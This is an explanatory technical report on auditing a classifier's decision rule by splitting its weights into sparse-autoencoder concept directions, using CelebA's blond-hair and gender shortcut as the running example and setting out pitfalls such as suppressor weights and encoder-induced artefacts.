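# Auditing a classifier's decision rule by splitting it into learned concept directions

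## Linear classifiers, shortcuts and concept dictionaries

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or messages, into categories. In many of these systems, the last step is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number the network has computed for an input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. In auditing by concept directions, an auditor compares these weights with a large collection of directions, each of which represents a concept a person can name, such as "blonde woman" or "snow", and looks for concepts that should not affect the decision.

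The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It combines small classifiers fitted to a network's internals with sparse coding, a 1990s technique for describing signals with few components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the history of both techniques.

### From activations to a decision

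A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The network's final output is usually called an embedding. One version of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space, has embeddings of 512 numbers.

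A linear classifier holds one weight for each entry of the activation. Write x for the activation, θ for the weight vector and b for a constant. The score, or logit, is

θ·x + b = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d + b.

Suppose an activation has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a blond-hair classifier has weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, with a constant of −0.5. Multiplying each entry by its weight gives 3, −0.5 and −1, and adding these to the constant gives a score of 1. A positive score means "blond". A fixed S-shaped function converts the score into a probability, here about 73%.

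A linear classifier is called a head when it is the network's own last layer. In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), the head of a hair-colour classifier takes an activation of 2,048 numbers and has two sets of weights, one for "blond" and one for "not blond". Only the difference between the two scores matters, so one set can be subtracted from the other to give a single weight vector.

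A probe is a linear classifier that researchers add to a trained network without changing the network itself. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, which measure something without changing it. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict the object category of each picture. The error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. Training explains part of this pattern because it directly optimizes the last layer to make the categories separable by a weighted sum, while earlier layers become separable only as a by-product.

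A probe can also detect properties the network was never trained to predict, so it can serve as an inexpensive monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that reads a deployed language model's activations and triggers a countermeasure against misuse when its score passes a threshold. The paper's best probes outperformed language models doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Barez and colleagues warn that finding information in a network's activations does not settle what one may conclude from it. That caution matters less for this kind of monitor, because the probe itself makes the decision being audited.

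### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A classifier can give right answers for the wrong reasons. The literature has several overlapping terms for this, two of which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes. Data contain a spurious correlation when the label is correlated with an attribute that the classifier is not meant to use. A classifier takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that attribute, which not every classifier trained on such data will do. In this report, the attribute itself is called a confound. This use is looser than in statistics, where a confounder is a common cause of two variables.

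Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on the correlation's strength or origin. In a dataset for training a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the background may correlate with the label because waterbirds appear more often in front of water in the world. Another correlation might exist only in the dataset, for instance if all the waterbird pictures came from one photographer who signs the corner. If the task were to identify habitats instead, the background would be the relevant evidence and the bird would be the confound.

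Ordinary training does little to prevent shortcuts. It rewards correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them, so the network tends to rely on an attribute that is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one.

Ordinary testing also does not reveal shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The training pictures always showed the stars at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answers on the first test, so accuracy on that test cannot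 show which rule the network learned.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) point out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. In a well-known case, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays picked up hospital-specific markers on the scans. It performed well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but badly on scans from new hospitals.

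### Blond hair in CelebA

Much of the research on shortcuts uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), paid annotators labeled the pictures for 40 attributes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the dataset into a test of spurious correlation. The classifier predicts whether the person is blond, and gender, recorded as male or female, is the confound. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list the number of training images for each combination of hair color and gender, and *ExMap* (2024) adds the counts for the test set.

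| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44% | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41% | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14% | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1% | 180 |

Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set. Nearly a quarter of the women are blond, compared with about 2% of the men, so a classifier gains a lot by lowering the score of anyone who looks male. The test set has almost the same proportions, so a classifier that got all 180 blond men in it wrong and everyone else right would still reach 99.1% accuracy.

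Worst-group accuracy reveals this. The evaluator divides the test images into four groups by label and confound, measures accuracy in each and reports the lowest. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 99.9%. The network classified the few blond men in its training images almost perfectly but misclassified most new ones.

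Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, then tested which part of the network was at fault. They replaced only the head, training the new one on equal numbers of images from the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The activations already contained the necessary information about hair, but the old head had weighted it badly. This suggests that an auditor can find traces of a shortcut in the weight vector.

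Measuring worst-group accuracy is not enough for an audit, partly because the groups can be small. With 180 blond men in the test set, the statistical error on a figure like 41% is around four percentage points, and most datasets are smaller than CelebA. The greater difficulty is that somebody must first suspect the confound and label it. Even in CelebA, the right label is not obvious. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women account for 99% of the pictures with the label for lipstick and practically all of those with heavy makeup, so a classifier that relies on makeup could make much the same errors as one that relies on gender.

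Sagawa and colleagues tried such a substitution with a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when they supplied the gender labels and 78.9% when they instead supplied labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. A rough proxy for the confound therefore helped, but a person still had to identify one.

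### Concepts as directions

A concept dictionary is meant to spare the auditor some of this guesswork. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the classic example from language, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If this holds generally, adding some amount of one fixed vector makes a representation more female, whatever else it represents.

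*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false, since language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including for gender and sentiment, but evidence for one concept in one model does not automatically carry over to another concept or model. Even "gender" has meant different things in different experiments. One used pairs of words such as king and queen, and another used sentences about nurses.

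The choice of concept can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white stones, which a human auditor could easily have tried first, were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my" and "your" stones reached 99%.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) emphasises that a successful probe also does not prove that a concept has a single direction. For example, a flat boundary might separate photographs with hats from those without, even though adding a hat shifts the activation one way for children and another way for adults. An audit can still work if the strong hypothesis fails, as long as the particular concepts behind the classifier's shortcuts have reasonably consistent directions in the layer the classifier uses as input.

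### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

The usual tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to take activations apart and put them together again. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, give a standard form in two lines:

z = Π(W_enc(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Wz + b₀

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b₀ from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc and adds another constant vector b. This produces one number for each dictionary entry. The function Π then makes these numbers sparse. In the variant Kaushik and colleagues use, it keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

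The second line is the decoder. The columns of W are the dictionary directions w₁, w₂ and so on. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in z, sums the results and adds b₀ back to get x̂, an approximate copy of the original activation. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to minimize the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂, over many examples.

For CLIP, Kaushik and colleagues learned a dictionary of 8,192 directions in a 512-dimensional space and allowed each embedding to use at most 32 of them. Because the dictionary has sixteen times as many directions as the space has dimensions, a few directions can be enough to describe any one picture, and different pictures can use different ones.

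*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common alternative to a fixed limit, which adds a penalty for nonzero entries in z to the reconstruction error. With either approach, making z sparser tends to make the reconstruction less accurate, but the method needs both sparsity and accuracy. Without sparsity, a dictionary this large could reproduce the activations perfectly using directions that mean nothing in particular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if training ignored the reconstruction error, the encoder could produce tidy labels that fail to preserve the activation.

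Dictionary learning doesn't require labelled examples. It searches for directions without a predefined list of properties (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), so it can reveal a confound that nobody thought to test for. However, the directions are unlabelled, and somebody has to work out afterwards what each one represents. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that they represent anything a person would recognise. If two properties always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

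The dictionary directions and the classifier's weight vector occupy the same space, so an auditor can compare them. Kaushik and colleagues trained a blond-hair probe on CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs and used their dictionary to look for concepts that influenced its decisions. An auditor can calculate which concepts move the classifier's score, but whether they should move it depends on what the classifier is for. When the task is hair colour, "woman" is a confound, and a dictionary direction named "blonde woman" mixes that confound with the attribute the classifier should detect.

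## How the weights are compared with a dictionary

The audit relies on linearity. Apart from the constant, a linear classifier's score for a sum of vectors equals the sum of their scores. So if an activation splits into dictionary directions, its score splits into one term for each direction.

### Splitting the score

The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild is the residual, r = x − x̂. Including it makes the decomposition exact:

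x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_p w_p + b₀ + r,

where p is the number of dictionary directions. Taking the inner product of both sides with the weight vector θ, and adding the classifier's constant b, gives

θ·x + b = Σ z_i(w_i·θ) + θ·b₀ + θ·r + b.

The left side is the logit. The sum on the right runs over all the directions, but for any one input most terms are zero because their z_i is zero. In the CLIP dictionary of Kaushik and colleagues, at most 32 of the 8,192 terms are nonzero. The terms θ·b₀ and b are the same for every input, so they cannot explain why one photograph scores higher than another.

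The idea predates the current interest in sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) split a network's activation into components trained in advance on a large corpus of concepts, and calculated how much each component added to the prediction.

Published audits tend to drop the residual term. Kaushik and colleagues write the score as approximately Σ z_i(w_i·θ). Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which studies a probe for true and false statements in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. They did check their dictionary's accuracy, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between original and rebuilt activations. At a cosine of 0.89, the residual r is at least 46% as long as the original activation. Its effect on the score also depends on its direction, since θ·r is close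 to zero if r is nearly perpendicular to θ. Dictionary training makes r short but does nothing to make it perpendicular to a particular classifier's weights.

The part the dictionary misses may also contain the confound. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary from the CLIP embeddings of 15,000 words and two-word phrases. By cosine similarity, it often reconstructed image embeddings no better than a dictionary of random directions, although it kept much of CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures to category names. They attribute the poor reconstruction to "non-semantic" properties of a picture that the dictionary misses, such as lighting and camera orientation. Either could be a confound, for instance if two hospitals photograph skin lesions under different lamps.

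Calculating θ·r takes one more inner product per input, so the auditor has little reason to omit it. The auditor can then count how many decisions would change without this term. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, go further by treating the residual as an extra dictionary entry, specific to each input, so that the parts always add up to the original.

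### Three measures

A concept can be present in an activation without affecting the decision. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass, where the network may represent the grass without using it to recognise the dog. The auditor therefore has to measure how much each direction affects the classifier's decision. The identity provides three measures, each suited to a different question.

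| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | w_i·θ | How much does the logit rise for each unit of this direction? |
| Contribution | z_i(w_i·θ) | How much does this direction add to the logit of this input? |
| Difference in mean contribution | (z̄_i⁺ − z̄_i⁻)(w_i·θ) | How much does this direction separate the two classes in these data? |

In the last row, z̄_i⁺ and z̄_i⁻ are the averages of z_i over the positive and negative examples.

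The alignment score is calculated from the weights and the dictionary, without any inputs. Kaushik et al. and Tiwari et al. both rank directions by this score and call it a direction's contribution, although it does not depend on whether the direction is ever active. Scores are comparable across directions only if the directions have the same length, because doubling w_i and halving every z_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the score. Kaushik et al. avoid this problem by scaling every direction to length 1, so the score depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and w_i.

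The w_i in these formulas are the decoder's directions. The encoder also has a vector for each entry, but the auditor should not compare it with θ because it only determines when the entry is active (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026).

A direction's contribution combines its alignment score with its activity on one input. Fel and colleagues show that several established ways of measuring importance reduce to this quantity, up to a constant, when the classifier is a linear last layer. One of them sets z_i to zero and records how far the logit falls. They also prove that ranking concepts by contribution is optimal on a standard test that removes concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and tracks the fall in the logit. Contributions add up, so removing the largest first makes the logit fall as fast as possible. The proof assumes that the dictionary rebuilds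 the activation perfectly, so it does not cover θ·r.

Alignment and contribution can rank directions quite differently, because a direction can be close to θ but rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues trained a filter to select directions whose contributions together reproduce their probe's score. Only 3 of its top 16 were also among the 16 with the largest alignment scores, ignoring sign. Removing the filter's 16 directions shifted the probe's score by about 40%, compared with 16% for the 16 best-aligned ones.

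The difference in mean contribution follows from averaging the identity over each class and subtracting. The constants cancel, which leaves

mean positive logit − mean negative logit = Σ (z̄_i⁺ − z̄_i⁻)(w_i·θ) + θ·(r̄⁺ − r̄⁻).

In a collection of face photographs, a direction for "portrait" would add almost nothing to this sum, however large its alignment score, because it is about equally active in both classes. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, propose a similar subtraction for steering vectors, which are added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They suggest encoding the positive and negative examples separately and subtracting one set of z values from the other.

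Averages can hide a shortcut that affects only a few inputs. *ConSim* (2025), a method for evaluating concept-based explanations, instead uses a concept's largest contribution among the inputs that the classifier assigns to a class. Fel and colleagues count how often each concept contributes most. In their analysis of an image classifier's "lemon" category, peel texture contributed most in 90% of the pictures. An auditor looking for a rare confound would benefit from checking the maximum as well as the mean.

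### A direction that mixes hair and gender

A small example shows why these numbers need care. Suppose activations have only two entries, the first for blond hair and the second for being a woman. The dictionary has three directions, each of length 1: "blond" (1, 0), "woman" (0, 1) and "blonde woman" (0.8, 0.6). A hair-only probe has weights (2, 0) and ignores gender. A mixed probe has weights (1.6, 1.2) and uses both. The alignment scores are:

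| Direction | Hair-only probe (2, 0) | Mixed probe (1.6, 1.2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "blond" (1, 0) | 2 | 1.6 |
| "woman" (0, 1) | 0 | 1.2 |
| "blonde woman" (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 2 |

"Blonde woman" scores highly for both probes, including the one that ignores gender, because its direction consists largely of hair colour. Its high score is therefore not evidence that a classifier relies on gender. The score for "woman" distinguishes the probe that uses gender from the one that ignores it.

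If the dictionary had no separate "woman" direction, the auditor could subtract the part of the compound's score that hair explains. The inner product of "blonde woman" and "blond" is 0.8, so for the hair-only probe, hair explains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is the whole score. For the mixed probe, hair explains 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 of the score of 2, and the remaining 0.72 comes from gender.

The compound direction also allows the same score to be split into different contributions. For example, if a blonde woman's activation is (1, 1), the mixed probe gives her a score of 2.8, ignoring constants. The dictionary can rebuild her activation exactly as one unit of "blond" plus one unit of "woman", with contributions of 1.6 and 1.2. It can also use 1.25 units of "blonde woman" plus 0.25 units of "woman", which rebuilds the activation just as exactly but gives contributions of 2.5 and 0.3. The total is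 the same, but the contribution labelled "woman" is three quarters smaller. A dictionary trained with a penalty on the sum of the z values would favour the second version, whose values add up to 1.5 instead of 2.

The difference in mean contribution also depends on the data. Suppose the dictionary has only the "blond" and "woman" directions, and each has a value of 1 when the attribute is present and 0 otherwise. In CelebA's training set, women make up 94% of the blond people and 52% of the others, a difference of about 0.43. Multiplying this by the mixed probe's alignment score of 1.2 gives 0.51 for "woman", compared with 1.6 for "blond", so gender accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the class averages. It accounts for none of the gap for the hair-only probe. If the auditor used a sample with equal proportions of women in both classes, the mixed probe's figure for "woman" would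 also be zero, even though its weights had not changed. An auditor who balances the data, which is good practice in many fairness tests, would therefore miss the shortcut when using this measure.

### Decomposing the weights or replacing the classifier

An auditor can also use a dictionary to describe the weight vector itself, as θ ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + …, with only a few nonzero coefficients β. These coefficients are different from the alignment scores, which Kaushik and colleagues call the coefficients of θ in the dictionary. For directions of length 1, the two generally agree only if the directions are at right angles to one another, and at most 512 of their 8,192 directions could be. In the example above, the mixed probe's weights are exactly twice "blonde woman", so the sparsest description has a single term. The weights are also exactly 1.6 times "blond" plus 1.2 times "woman". Both descriptions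 are correct, and an auditor learns nothing more about how the probe behaves by choosing between them.

The method for finding the coefficients must allow negative values, because a classifier lowers its score for some concepts. Mayne and colleagues found that passing the vector through the encoder gives misleading results, and they point to gradient pursuit, an algorithm that fits a sparse sum step by step, as an alternative. Gradient pursuit must still handle negative coefficients.

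A bigger departure is to train a new classifier on the z values. Each of its weights belongs to a named concept, so the weights show which concepts it uses. Bhalla and colleagues trained such classifiers on CelebA to recognise gender and glasses. When they set the weights for glasses-related concepts to zero, accuracy on glasses fell from 88% to 59%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 89% to 85%. This is good evidence about the new classifiers, but much weaker evidence about a classifier trained on the original embeddings, which could use information that the dictionary discards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes a related distinction between using sparse codes to interpret an embedding and using them to train a classifier.

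A substitute classifier can be as accurate as the original and still rely on different directions. Tiwari and colleagues trained several versions of a truth probe that differed only in the strength of the penalty on large weights. All of them classified 98% to 100% of the training statements correctly. Of the 30 most important directions in the version without a penalty, about 23 were also in the top 30 under a weak penalty, but only about 4 were under the strongest, so an audit of the most heavily penalized version would have described the unpenalized one badly.

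A recent method for CLIP lies between the two approaches. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its embedding v with the text embedding t of each category name. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) learn a matrix A with one column per concept and multiply both embeddings by it. To score a category, they multiply the picture's value for each concept by the category's value and add up the results. They describe the explanation as faithful by construction, which is true of their own classifier. However, their score is vAAᵀt and CLIP's original score is v·t, and the two are equal for all embeddings only if AAᵀ is the identity matrix.

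Training keeps the two classifiers' predictions close. On four of the five datasets, the new classifier came within about one percentage point of CLIP on a measure that combines accuracy on training categories and on new ones. On the full ImageNet benchmark of 1,000 categories, it reached 48.1%, compared with CLIP's 53.0%. The explanations describe the new classifier, so a company would have to deploy it, rather than keep CLIP, for them to describe the system in use.

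### Naming the directions

CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the auditor can name each direction after the nearest word or phrase. Kaushik and colleagues compare each direction with the text embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and choose the word or phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues had compiled this vocabulary from the captions of a large image collection.

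This method is quick and requires no human judgement, but it always returns a name, even when the best match is poor. The vocabulary also limits how specific a name can be. Bhalla and colleagues found that it lacked many of the animal species in ImageNet, such as the red-breasted merganser. Reporting the cosine similarity beside each name would at least show which matches are poor.

Nearest-word naming also relies on a direction meaning the same thing for pictures and text. Many directions in an ordinary dictionary do not. Kaushik and colleagues trained such a dictionary on SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, and found that only 3,206 of its 12,288 directions were ever active for both pictures and captions in their validation data. They therefore changed the training to reduce the penalty when a picture and its caption activate the same directions, and to hide the same randomly chosen directions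 from both. The number active for both rose to 6,972.

Language models usually have no such shared space. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes the common procedure, which is to collect the text on which a direction is most active and ask another language model to summarise what the examples have in common. For an image model, the auditor can look at the pictures that activate the direction most.

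Balasubramanian and Feizi propose an alternative that does not need a trained dictionary. They store 26 million activations with their surrounding text, and a language model searches this database for the closest matches to a given vector. The model proposes a concept, removes that concept's direction from the vector and searches again. In their tests, the descriptions were more specific than those from a sparse autoencoder, which were often generic. The database can also be extended without retraining. It initially had too little legal text to describe summaries of congressional bills, and adding a small set of legal documents fixed this.

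The nearest word describes what a direction adds to the activation, while the most activating examples show when the encoder activates it. These may not match, so it helps to check both where possible. For example, if a direction's nearest word is "woman" but its most activating pictures all show long hair, an audit report should not label it "woman".

### The audit step by step

1. **Extract the weights.** Take θ and b from the classifier in use. If a CLIP model chooses between two category names, θ is the difference between their text embeddings, after scaling each to length 1.

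2. **Choose a dictionary.** It should cover the layer that feeds the classifier and use the same preprocessing. Schnake and colleagues instead define the dictionary on the inputs, for example as striped patterns at different angles for images, or the measured spectra of known microbes for laboratory data. The same dictionary then works for different models. However, a deep network is not linear in its inputs, so one alignment score per entry is no longer enough. The auditor has to measure effects input by input, for instance by subtracting an entry and running the network again.

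3. **Encode a sample of inputs.** Use held-out inputs with the same imbalances as the training data. Record z and r, check that the terms add up to the logit, and count the decisions that change without θ·r.

4. **Rank the alignment scores.** Include the most negative as well as the most positive, because a blond-hair classifier can rely on gender by lowering the score for "man". If further nonlinear layers follow the activations, gradients have to replace the alignment scores. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients in this way to identify suspect concepts from examples without labels for the confound.

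5. **Calculate the contributions.** Compare their means between the two classes, and look for directions with large contributions to a few inputs, especially misclassified ones.

6. **Name the leading directions.** Check the names against the inputs that activate them most.

7. **Decide which concepts should not count.** This normally requires someone who knows what the classifier is for. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the choice by flagging concepts that influence a category's score but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The rule depends on having such data: in CelebA, where nearly all the blond people are women, it would be unlikely to flag gender.

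8. **Examine the suspects.** Compare any compound direction, such as "blonde woman", with simpler ones. Then remove the remaining suspects from the activations and measure how the classifier's decisions change.

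## Why a concept's score can mislead

A classifier can have a high alignment score for a concept that has no effect on its decisions, and low scores for a concept that affects them strongly. Some of these errors arise because a linear classifier uses some of its weights to cancel noise. Others arise because the dictionary divides the activations badly or leaves something out.

### Weights that cancel noise

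Suppose an activation has two entries. The first contains the signal s that the classifier needs, mixed with noise d. The second contains only the noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal and the noise are independent, and each has variance 1. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal weight vector is (1, −1). The second entry gets as large a weight as the first, even though it carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such an entry a suppressor variable.

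The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They warned neuroscientists against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a process takes place in the brain, since a surgeon who trusted such a map might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the first entry alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second had 0.04. The best combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92 and gave the second entry twice the weight of the first.

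Haufe and colleagues distinguish a classifier's weights, which they call a filter, from its pattern, which describes how strongly the classifier's score is reflected in each entry of the data. For a single classifier, the pattern is proportional to Cθ, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the first example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1, so the rows of C are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying by the weights gives

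Cθ = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

The pattern correctly shows that only the first entry contains the signal.

However, an auditor who wants to know what a classifier relies on should not replace its weights with its pattern. Each entry of Cθ is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the score, so it also reflects concepts that are only correlated with the ones the classifier uses. For example, the hair-only probe from earlier has weights (2, 0). If hair and gender occur together as they do in CelebA's training set, the probe's pattern is about (0.25, 0.11). The entry for gender is 43% as large as the entry for hair, even though the probe gives gender no weight, so an auditor relying on the pattern would report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

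The auditor should therefore use the weights to represent the classifier and a pattern to represent the concept. Concept activation vectors are directions learned from labelled examples. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to detect the concept and use its weights as the direction, but those weights may also be cancelling noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

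One test compared pattern and filter directions on a classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that shifts activations along (1, 1). The inner product of these vectors is 0, so the concept has no effect on the score. The pattern correctly showed no effect at every noise angle, while the filter's result changed with the angle. A second test used images with artificially inserted concepts and compared both kinds of direction with the true one in an image network. The patterns were closer to the true direction at every layer examined, although the filters were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept.

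A sparse autoencoder's dictionary directions are meant to be patterns, because the decoder describes what each concept adds to the activation. In the noise example, every activation is s times (1, 0) plus d times (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions correctly gives the signal an alignment score of 1 and the noise a score of 0. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0, 1) could describe the same activations, but its second direction would have a score of −1. Noise cancelling therefore produces a false alarm when a dictionary direction differs from how its concept actually shifts activations.

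A score for gender can mislead in the same way. Suppose a network's hair entry is 0.5 too high for women, whatever their hair colour, and a classifier with weights (2, −1) corrects for this. Being a woman shifts the activation by (0.5, 1), and the score for that shift is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the direction "woman" (0, 1) has a score of −1, so the classifier appears to penalise women. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about hiring models. A nonzero weight on a protected attribute could mean that the model uses the attribute to predict job performance, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other information.

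To tell these apart, the auditor can subtract the men's average activation from the women's and take the inner product of the difference with θ. The two groups must match in hair colour because the share of blond people in CelebA is 22 percentage points higher among women, and an unmatched comparison would give the hair-only probe a gender score of about 0.44 instead of 0. This check requires gender labels, but only after the auditor has used the dictionary to identify gender as a possible part of the decision rule.

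A quicker check is the difference in a direction's mean contribution between the two classes. A direction for x₂ is equally active in both, so this difference is 0 despite the large alignment score. In CelebA, the check can't show that the classifier ignores gender, because gender is correlated with hair colour whether or not the classifier uses it.

Removing correlations from the data before training does not reliably solve the problem either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several methods on a similar two-entry problem, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence. A suppressor can also be harmful. If x₂ begins to measure a different noise d′ after deployment, the score becomes s + d − d′. If d′ is independent of d and has the same variance, the noise variance is twice what it would be if the classifier ignored x₂.

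### Passing the weights through the encoder

An auditor might try feeding θ into the sparse autoencoder as if it were an activation and noting which directions become active. Mayne and colleagues investigated why this misleads in the case of steering vectors. They studied a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. To make it, they took 340 pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that showed the behaviour and one in an answer that did not, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then passed the vector through a published sparse autoencoder, followed by a vector consisting entirely of zeros. These were the five most active directions for the steering vector:

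| Direction | Value for the steering vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Most of these values come from constants that the encoder adds to its input. Ordinary activations share a large component that hardly depends on the text, and the encoder learns constants that offset it. For direction 4888, the constant is 86.2. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, so the constant no longer has anything to offset. Stretching the steering vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't restore that component.

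The encoder also cannot produce negative values. Of the directions that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector should have negative amounts of them. The encoder sets these to zero, and some then appear as positive amounts of other directions. For example, direction 14004 was active on the prompts without the behaviour, and direction 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The two point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.82), so the encoder represented a negative amount of 14004 as a positive amount of 3517.

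A classifier's weight vector has the same problems, although Mayne and colleagues did not test classifiers. There is no reason to expect it to contain the shared component, and splitting it into concept directions also requires negative values.

A plain inner product, w_i·θ, avoids most of this. It adds no constants, so a zero weight vector scores 0 on every direction. Changing the length of θ rescales all the scores without changing their order, and the scores can be negative. However, the inner product does not resolve the ambiguity between opposite directions. A weight vector of length 1 pointing exactly away from 14004 would score −1 on 14004 and +0.82 on 3517, so an auditor who ranked only the positive scores would see 3517 and miss 14004.

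*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports that dictionaries often contain separate directions for a concept and its opposite. They need both because most encoders allow only positive values. The paper's encoder instead keeps the largest values regardless of sign, so a single direction can represent both.

With an ordinary dictionary, the auditor can rule out directions that are almost never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how a dictionary's decoder can contain the right direction for a concept without the dictionary using it. If the encoder keeps only the largest values, other directions can repeatedly displace the right one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy experiment in which a well-trained dictionary contained close matches for 22 known features, but 2 of those matches were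 never active when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, the number was as high as 17.

### One concept spread over many directions

An auditor who examines directions one at a time can miss a concept that the dictionary divides among many of them. Suppose one direction has an alignment score of 1, and forty directions for different aspects of gender each score 0.05. If all of them are active with a strength of 1, the forty together add 2 to the logit, twice as much as the single direction, but none of the forty would appear on a short list of the highest scores. Even 21 of them, which would fit within the limit of 32 active directions in Kaushik and colleagues' CLIP dictionary, would outweigh the single direction.

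Each of the forty scores would also be indistinguishable from chance on its own. If θ and a random direction both have length 1 in a space of 512 dimensions, their inner product is typically around 0.04 in size. Among 8,192 random directions, the highest score would be about 0.17.

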